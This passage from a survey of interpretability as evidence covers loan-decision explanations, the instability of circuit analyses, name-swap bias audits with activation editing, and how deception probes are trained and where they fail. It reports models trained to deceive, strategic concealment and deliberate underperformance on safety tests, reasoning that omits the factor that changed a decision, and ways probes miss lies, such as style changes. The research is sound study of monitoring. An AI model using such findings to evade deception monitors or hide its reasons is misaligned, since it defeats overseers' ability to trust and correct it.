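### Does a truthful explanation require internals?

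The argument for looking inside the model starts with the legal requirement to give the real reasons for a decision. The Court referred to the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B's commentary refers to factors the lender actually considered. A complete loan file shows everything the model received, but not which parts influenced it. Rerunning the model with changed inputs can identify many of those parts, but only ones that somebody thought to change. For example, a model might penalise an unusual combination of employer and postcode that no tester varied.

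Orgad and colleagues make a broader version of this argument about safety. They ask whether testing only inputs and outputs is enough to audit a model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. They conclude that without interpretability, nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve. They may be right about a model's aims, but a bank explaining a refusal has the narrower task of accounting for one decision.

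The first argument for keeping records is the wording of the duties, none of which mentions a model's activations. The Court also decided that even a complete formula would not be an adequate explanation. A full record would include the inputs, the prompt, the model version, every tool call and reply, the output, and who approved it and when. With that record, the bank can describe the model's role, correct false data and rerun the case.

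The bank can also make the explanation easier by giving the model less to decide. Suppose the model only extracts figures from the documents, and a fixed rule refuses any loan that would take monthly repayments above 40% of income. If the applicant earns €2,400 a month and would repay €1,020, the share is 42.5% and the rule refuses the loan. The applicant can check both figures and the division. If the figures are correct, the explanation doesn't need to cover how the model found them.

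However, a log can show that an officer clicked "approve" without showing that the officer considered the case. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists missing audit trails and opaque reasoning as separate failures of AI agents, and its example of opaque reasoning is a loan decision that nobody can audit. A perfect log would supply the missing audit trail, but the reasoning could remain opaque.

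Records combined with reruns are currently the better evidence for explaining a single decision. They measure how a change in the applicant's data affects the result, which is close to what the applicant has a right to know. Internal methods do not yet produce explanations that a bank could safely put in a letter. Mahale found that conclusions drawn from circuits often depended on which reasonable choices the analyst made. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field lacks the standards outsiders need to certify its findings.

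Internal methods could still suggest which tests to run. If an SAE feature apparently related to nationality is strongly active while the model reads a loan file, the bank has a reason to change the applicant's name and nationality and run the case again. Even if the feature's label is wrong, the rerun would show whether the change affects the recommendation. In Mahale's scheme for turning circuits into legal statements, the statement for an overseer begins with the layers that contribute most, while the one for the affected person begins with the part of the input that mattered.

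### Who can read the activations

The developer of a proprietary model can read its activations, and anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines can read that model's activations. A business that uses a proprietary model through an API, which sends text to the developer's servers and returns the answer, usually cannot read them. It receives text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. The bank in the example can therefore rerun the case but cannot train a probe or search for a circuit.

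The amended Article 25(4) of the AI Act gives the bank some bargaining power. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaches of this duty can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty starts in December 2027 for credit systems, along with the other high-risk duties. The agreement has to reflect "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so it does not clearly have to include activations. A developer could argue that documentation and test access are enough while researchers still dispute what internal evidence shows.

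Regulators can demand more than customers can. The EU's AI Office may order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. But its exclusive powers mainly cover systems provided by the same company or corporate group that developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A bank's tool built on another company's model would normally fall outside those powers.

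Even a bank with access would need a lot of storage to keep every activation. A loan file of 10,000 tokens, read by a 40-layer model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, produces about 1.6 billion numbers, or 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. The file's text takes up only a few dozen kilobytes. If the bank keeps the exact text and the developer keeps the exact model version, the developer can recompute the activations if a dispute arises, apart from small numerical differences. A bank that wants this option needs a contract that requires the developer to keep that version for at least as long as an applicant can challenge the decision.

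## Circuits and interventions as evidence in a compliance file

A regulator's technical file must describe a system's general logic, and a provider might try to do this by identifying the parts of the model that produce a decision. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) favours this kind of evidence. It suggests that auditors could trace outputs to circuits, and that a regulator could use circuits to confirm that a model's decision rules respect anti-discrimination norms. It is a position paper without experiments, and it also warns of "explanation theater", persuasive explanations that fail under scrutiny. A basic test of any explanation based on circuits is whether a second competent analyst, working on the same model, would produce the same one.

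### How researchers find a circuit

A language model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and often study it in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 156 components. An edge connects two components if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. The model has 32,491 edges, counting each head's three inputs separately and including edges from the embedding and to the final output.

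To find out which components matter, an analyst uses activation patching. Here the second run uses a corrupted prompt, for example with "Peter" in place of the second "John", so that the sentence no longer favours Mary over John. The software then repeats the corrupted run but restores one component's original activation. The effect of component k, in a formula adapted from Lan and colleagues, is

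Δ(k) = M(corrupted run with k restored) − M(corrupted run)

where M measures the behaviour, for instance as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose M is 0.2 in the corrupted run, 2.0 with head A restored and 0.3 with head B restored. The effects are 1.8 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps A and drops B. The analyst can also do the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into the original run to see how far M falls. Both procedures work for edges as well as components.

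Testing every edge separately takes a lot of compute. ACDC, an early automated method, repeatedly removes the edges that have the smallest measured effect on the output. Attribution methods save time by estimating the effects from the gradient, which shows how fast M changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) · gradient of M

The analyst keeps the edges with the largest effects and checks how well the model performs the task with the others disabled. An attribution graph is a similar map for a single prompt. Its nodes are usually learned features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks, and each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to a later one.

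### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale measured how much an analyst's choices affect what a provider would file. Mahale tested GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and varied seven choices: the scoring method, the method of disabling an edge, the method of corrupting the prompt, the measure of behaviour, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

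The plan had 18,480 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed in the software library, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim. A fixed program converted each circuit into a statement for the technical file. The statement gave the layers that contributed most (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model to write the statements because variation in its output would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

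The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. Suppose ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90 = 0.689. The most common statement has a share of 0.5.

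Mahale's filing criterion uses that largest share. A statement is fit to file at tolerance α if

largest share ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, eight of the ten analyses would have to agree, so a split of 5, 3 and 2 fails.

The GPT-2 results fail too. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common statement made up 41.1% of the total, about half of what the loosest registered tolerance requires. That statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, while the next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. Across circuits of every size, 47.9% of the statements named early layers and 43.6% named late ones. Both could be partly true if the mechanism runs through many layers, but each names one group as dominant, and a supervisor who received both would have no way to choose between them.

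The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale divided the number of edges two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either, and the median was 4%. Two circuits of 200 edges with that overlap share about 15 edges, while random circuits of that size would share one or two.

### What fixing the choices achieves

A regulator could reduce the problem by standardising the measure of behaviour, but not solve it. Fixing that measure helped more than fixing any of the other six choices, yet it still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Circuit size, which is a result of the analysis and not one of the seven choices, made a much larger difference.

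| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same measure of behaviour | 59.4% |
| Size omitted from the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size omitted from the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

At equal size, the circuits were more stable than random sets of edges, so they carry some information about the model. In the pooled data, the circuits had a higher flip rate (73.2%) than random ones (67.7%). But random circuits of 1,000 edges or more lower the random rate, because they touch every component and always produce the same statement.

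The figure of about 27% combines very different results for small and large circuits. For circuits of up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at each size. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges it was zero, but only because the statement had become so vague that every circuit produced it, including random circuits of those sizes.

Mahale is the sole author, and the results cover one small model and one task. One of the four measures of behaviour accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%, because the threshold rule rejected far more circuits under the other three. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a plan to repeat a smaller version of the study on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it.

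### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits with different edges might still perform the same function. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The team used four sets of tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

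Circuits from different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but these differences are weak evidence that the models process rare tokens in a special way. Edges found with one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected the difference between mechanisms in small transformers trained on a task that required two.

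For a technical file, the team's results suggest repeating the analysis and reporting only the edges that appear in most runs. An auditor should also ask which edges the analyst left active when testing the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, not just those the method selected. This practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in the Pythia experiments.

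Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable. On average, two circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 60% of examples, about what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Kappa is a weak test when circuits are accurate, however. Suppose two circuits each answer 95% of prompts correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, but their kappa is zero. Mahale's most accurate circuits were close to this case: they were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, had ten edges and were right about 51% of the time. A circuit that barely performs the task is a poor explanation of how the model does it, and a filing rule that first required good performance would exclude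 many of the circuits behind the 73.2% figure.

Even perfect performance doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. These algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

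Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of a network that computes XOR, and several valid interpretations of a given circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and tested each by changing the network's internal states and checking whether its output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. The accepted tests therefore don't single out one explanation, a problem researchers call non-identifiability. The team suggests that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the model will do or shows how to change it.

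### Making the analysis auditable

Published research has the same problem. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network produced the same behaviour. A third paper found both partly right, but the first two had used methods too different for a direct comparison.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms of published work. Experts would turn the practices that proved useful into guidelines, and a separate system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Their example checks include trying several kinds of prompt, reporting cases where the explanation fails, and running the method on a random model to confirm that it finds nothing. They don't offer a finished standard, and they warn that passing a checklist could create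 a false sense of rigour.

Mahale's criterion could serve as one of these checks. The provider would list the defensible choices, publish the program that converts circuits into statements, and report how often the most common statement appeared. The regulator would not have to decide which analysis was correct. But a provider could pass by listing few choices or by making a statement so vague that every circuit supports it, as happened with the circuits of 5,000 edges. Also requiring a minimum accuracy and a comparison with random circuits would strengthen the protocol. Vagueness alone was not enough for the GPT-2 results to pass, though. The least detailed statement Mahale prepared for an affected person had only two possible versions, and the more common one appeared only 72.9% of the time.

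### Testing whether race or gender changes a decision

An analyst can test whether an applicant's race or gender changes a decision by swapping names, as with the bank's loan files, without having to identify a circuit. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this test for hiring, then edited the models' activations to see whether the difference in decisions disappeared.

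Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate, changing only the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was under two percentage points in all four open models. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

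When gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

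### Editing the activations

For the internal test, Karvonen and Marks computed difference-of-means directions for race and gender from a separate set of synthetic prompts. After rescaling, each direction u has length 1. They found the average score along u for each group and took the midpoint, b. For every activation v, the software then computes

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This moves the activation to the midpoint along u and leaves its components at right angles to u unchanged. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups' average scores are 5 and 1, so b is 3. An activation of (3, 4) scores 5. Subtracting 2u gives (1.8, 2.4), which scores 3. An activation from the other group would also score 3 after this change, so the score along u would no longer distinguish the two groups.

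The software applied the edit at every token and every layer of the four open models. This typically reduced the gaps to below one percentage point, and they never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé had no name but listed membership of an alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals other things, such as prestige, but directions computed from other data with explicit racial cues reduced this gap too, which supports the view that the models were inferring race.

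The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It changed average acceptance rates in settings without bias by at most 1.8 points.

This evidence avoids many of the problems with circuits because it concerns a measurable change in decisions. Two analysts could compute different directions and still compare the gap before and after the edit. But the result depends heavily on the prompt, and some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. A provider that tested only the simple version would have reported almost no bias, so its file should give results for the prompts it uses.

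The edit may not work as well elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work on two small models in which a similar edit removed about half the bias and generalized poorly to other prompt formats. No one else seems to have published a replication of their edit.

### Later tests of hiring and lending

Other researchers have reproduced the bias itself. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same résumés but tested the models without examining their internals. They found unexplained preferences for female candidates in five of seven models, and for candidates with Black-sounding names also in five. The effects were 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 in the earlier work. They think the effects were smaller because their models reasoned before answering.

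Their method also helps with factors that no tester thought to vary. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might matter. The method then creates versions of each application with and without the attribute, and uses a statistical test to check whether the tested model's decisions differ. It reports an attribute only if the tested model seldom cites it as a reason. On loan applications, it found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. When the team planted hidden biases in a model, the method detected 85% of them. It misses any attribute that the first language model doesn't suggest.

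Results for one model may not hold for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, with no significant gap in 2026. Prompt instructions also do not reliably remove bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, five models still favoured women after the prompt told them to disregard names and gender.

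### Equal outcomes with race still represented inside

A mortgage experiment produced the opposite pattern, with no gap in the decisions but a strong effect from an internal intervention. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved about 27% of each group. It approved only the White-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10, a difference of 0.13 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 0.6. The name changed the outcome in those 22 pairs, which the average gap doesn't show.

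Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the model with the difference-of-means direction between the two groups. Applying it in the middle layers at 40 times its natural size turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-named applicants into refusals. Steering the opposite way on approved Black-named applicants had little effect, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. Steering with differences between names from the same racial group also changed far fewer decisions, but those differences were smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push.

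Qwen2.5-14B showed the reverse asymmetry, with decisions for Black-named applicants easier to change. Steering did not work reliably on Llama-3.1-8B. A search with sparse autoencoders found no feature that clearly represented race in Gemma, so a bank that relied on such features to decide what to test would have missed it.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs alone is not enough. Their steering result shows that racial information can change Gemma's decisions when amplified far beyond its normal level, but not that it does so in ordinary use. In a bank's compliance file, the matched applications are the direct evidence of how the tool treats applicants now. The steering result is a reason to rerun the matched applications after any change to the prompt or the model.

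## How deception probes are trained and where they stop working

Anyone who trains a deception probe has to decide which examples to label deceptive, and that decision largely determines what the probe detects. The decision is necessary because there is no direct check for deception comparable to the one a bank has when it edits its model's activations and compares loan decisions before and after.

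### Errors, lies, roles and misleading truths

Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in an accident, and it has. Answering "no" is an error if the dealer's records omit the accident and a lie if they show it. If the buyer asked the chatbot to play a crooked salesman in a comedy sketch, the "no" is part of the role. The chatbot could also reply, truthfully, that the car passed its last inspection without a fault, which may leave the buyer believing there was no accident.

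*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines lying as giving false statements despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical version of this definition from the Liars' Bench benchmark, in which a model believes whatever it consistently asserts when it has no pressure to lie. This separates lies from errors, because a chatbot with incomplete records would give the same wrong answer with or without that pressure.

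Researchers disagree about whether deception probes should flag false statements made in role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They argue that users read the same false claim whatever the reason for it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to want detectors that ignore harmless role-play. A company has to choose between these aims before it labels any training data.

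The reply about the inspection falls outside the definitions of lying but inside some definitions of deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts deliberate attempts to conceal information as deception, as well as attempts to fabricate it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition. It classes output as deceptive if the output conveys the opposite of a truth available to the system and if someone believing it would help the system carry out its instructions.

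*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. To get deceptive examples, most researchers tell the model to deceive.

### The standard recipe

The usual starting point is the method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). According to Natarajan and colleagues, the researchers insert a simple factual statement, which the model didn't write, into the model's reply under two different prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.

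They then record the activation at every token of the reply except the last five, and train a logistic regression to predict which prompt came before the reply. For a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the", the recording stops before the word that would make the sentence true or false. The classifier therefore has to rely on how the prompt changed the model's processing.

The probe scores each token of a new answer, and the software averages the scores. Liars' Bench sets the threshold at the average score that only 1% of answers to ordinary instructions exceed. This requires no examples of deception, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch any. Averaging can also hide a short lie, as it hid short attacks in long prompts.

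The original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on situations quite unlike its training data, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test, but it also flagged some honest answers as deceptive.

### What the training contrast teaches

Because the text is the same in both copies, the classifier can learn only the effect of the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows the consequence with Google's Gemma 3 models, which wrote their own answers to factual questions under honest or deceptive instructions. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite being told to lie. On the two models where Kumar separated these examples from the real lies, the probe's AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for both groups. The probe had learned to detect the instruction, or perhaps an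 intention to deceive, but not whether the answer was false.

Training only on honest conversations creates a different ambiguity. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game where the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

| Conversation | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
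| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained on ally conversations could be detecting either column, because the two are identical there. In rival conversations they are opposites, so for any probe

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the required answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived every rival. A probe then fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value of a bit given in the prompt when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a score far below 0.5 doesn't mean the information has gone. The second probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled rival conversations, and it may have just read a stored copy of the bit from the prompt.

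Testing a probe on additional honest conversations also doesn't show whether it will work on other kinds of conversation. Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both scored perfectly on ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

von Klinski and colleagues looked for similar ambiguities in published probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them honest and half in the voice of 15 characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In their first test, the prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every honest one follows an ordinary assistant prompt. In the second, they inserted both answers after the same character prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. It asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then offered the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in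 square brackets.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained to separate | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
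| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, with more facts and ordered falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe was trained in the standard way, and it performed below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. Comparing replies to the same prompt fixed that problem but did not separate truthfulness from obedience. Models usually obey by telling the truth, so the two occur together in most training data.

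The last row is the team's own probe. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because its training data include questions where the prompt orders a wrong answer, so a truthful reply is disobedient. The 0.976 is better evidence, although an honest answer also goes against the prompt in that test. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 with the same character prompt, so there must be other confusions that nobody has identified.

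Natarajan and colleagues may have found the same confusion in a more realistic case. They told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked it whether Boeing had known about software faults before two crashes. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive.

### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which training choices matter most. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The subject and structure of the factual statements accounted for 2.5%, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. Rewording an instruction such as "pretend to be deceptive" can therefore change the results much more than adding facts about geography to a training set about whales.

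The team then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, evasion and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the team made that choice after seeing the results. When they split a dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

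A fairer test used synthetic examples for which the team knew the type of deception in advance. The probe for that type beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies gave very similar scores to one another, so they may not detect different things. The evasion probe had a near-perfect AUROC on synthetic evasions, which is the closest the experiment came to detecting statements that are true but misleading. But many other probes also did well on those examples, and the model had evaded because it was prompted to.

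Specialised prompts helped most on part of MASK, a benchmark that gives a model a reason to lie and separately checks what it says without that pressure. The AUROC there rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which means the probe would still rank a deceptive response and an honest one in the wrong order about three times in ten.

Using a more flexible classifier does not make up for unsuitable training data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several probe designs on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small. An ordinary linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47, and one that could also use interactions between pairs of activation values averaged 0.42. Probes trained on half of each test dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half, so the activations contained usable information. Sparse autoencoder features worked about as well as the original activations.

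### Changes of style

Deception probes can fail even when only the style of the answer changes. Kumar's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on plain answers to factual questions. When the models answered in eight styles, including pirate, robot and sarcastic, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, on the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so their answers lose the surface cues the probe had learned.

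Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the four left out to 0.979 and 0.983. On the 27-billion-parameter model, however, Kumar also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain answers already reached 0.921 on the same four styles. Varied training therefore added only about 0.06, and most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Both layers had looked almost perfect on plain answers, so a developer needs to test on varied styles when choosing a layer.

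Even with varied training, the probe scored lowest on sarcasm, at about 0.93 on both models. All the training examples came from instructions to be honest or deceptive, so the improved probe may only be better at detecting those instructions.

### How activations might represent deception

Probes could fail because researchers train them badly, or because deception has no single representation for a probe to find. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) gave early evidence that models represent deception along many separate directions in their activations. They had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a probe on the activation at the end of each argument. Probe accuracy was near chance for the smallest models, around 80% for ordinary models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and about 90% for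 a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

Small models can still have a detectable signal. Kumar's probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on a 1-billion-parameter model, although on an easier task. Boxo and colleagues found that smaller models were worse at producing deceptive arguments, which could have made those models' examples harder to classify.

To count the directions that carry information about deception, they trained a probe, removed the direction it used (much as Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender), and trained another on what remained, repeating this until a new probe did no better than chance. If all the information lay along one direction, the second probe would already be at chance. It took about 20 rounds on a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 on the largest. A model could represent one distinction redundantly in many directions, so these are not necessarily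 a hundred kinds of deception.

Kumar compared four possibilities for what deception probes detect, including a subspace, a cone and entropy. In a subspace, several directions matter, and both a direction and its opposite can represent deception. In a cone, only positive mixtures of certain directions represent deception. For example, fabrication and concealment might each have a direction, and adding the two would also give deception, but reversing either would not. Entropy is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

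| Proposed form | What it predicts | Kumar's result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | A probe for one kind of deception works on others | AUROC as low as 0.147 on another kind |
| Subspace | A few components stand out from random variation | None did |
| Cone | The signal is lopsided and reversing it does not give deception | Inconclusive |
| Entropy | Scores follow entropy, and removing its effect lowers AUROC by more than 0.10 | Correlation at most 0.454; AUROC fell by at most 0.004 |

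The best evidence against a single deception direction is that probes fail to transfer to new datasets. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 1.00 on similar examples but 0.147 on MASK. Retraining at the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't raise the average AUROC.

Kumar's other argument against a single direction is weaker. A probe limited to the one direction along which activations vary most reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe with five such directions exceeded 0.90. But the ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The comparison shows only that the linear probe's direction differs from the one with the most variation.

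Kumar tested for a subspace by comparing the differences between honest and deceptive activations with the same differences after randomly reversing signs. If each reversal applied to a whole difference, it would barely change the amount of variation along any line, so the test could easily miss a real subspace.

*Truth is Universal* (2024), an older proposal, studies truth rather than deception. It compares affirmative and negated statements because a probe trained on sentences like "The sky is green" can misjudge "The sky is not blue". To correct this, it uses a plane with one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence is negated. Testing on negated sentences would distinguish this method from one that uses a single direction. Moustafa and colleagues included such a probe in their comparison, and it averaged 0.48, so allowing for negation did little to help it transfer between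 kinds of lie.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, suggest that a usable direction may exist but ordinary training picks the wrong one. They trained probes on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. They expressed the activations in terms of principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and searched for the components that transferred best. They fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data.

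| Components used | Reports on insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language-model judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The search needed only 8 to 15 components on average, but it used labelled examples of the deception it was meant to catch. The judge, which had no such examples, read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and rated whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. Its choices closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on underperformance. The components the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred.

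If this holds more widely, Kumar's poor transfer results don't rule out a shared direction. But Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training dataset, and they didn't alter the components to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

### Separating knowledge from persona

Al Zami and colleagues tried to build directions without labelled lies. Their persona direction is the difference in mean activations between when the model plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The widest version compares 12 roles with 13. Their knowledge direction compares 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody can. They inserted the same denial of knowledge after every question, so the wording of the reply couldn't separate the two groups.

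The two directions make different predictions about one part of Liars' Bench, where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some denials are lies and others are honest, but many are worded identically. A detector of the model's knowledge should separate the lies from the honest denials, while one that responds to the wording shouldn't. The table gives AUROCs on these matching denials and compares them with those of 1,000 random directions. Random directions can do better than chance here, probably because the lies and the honest denials respond to different questions.

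| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Upper end of the random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction scored clearly above the random range on two models and narrowly above it on Qwen. The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies. On Llama, a persona direction built from roles that deny knowledge flagged 88% of the lies in this part of the benchmark, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials, because it was mostly detecting the words "I do not know".

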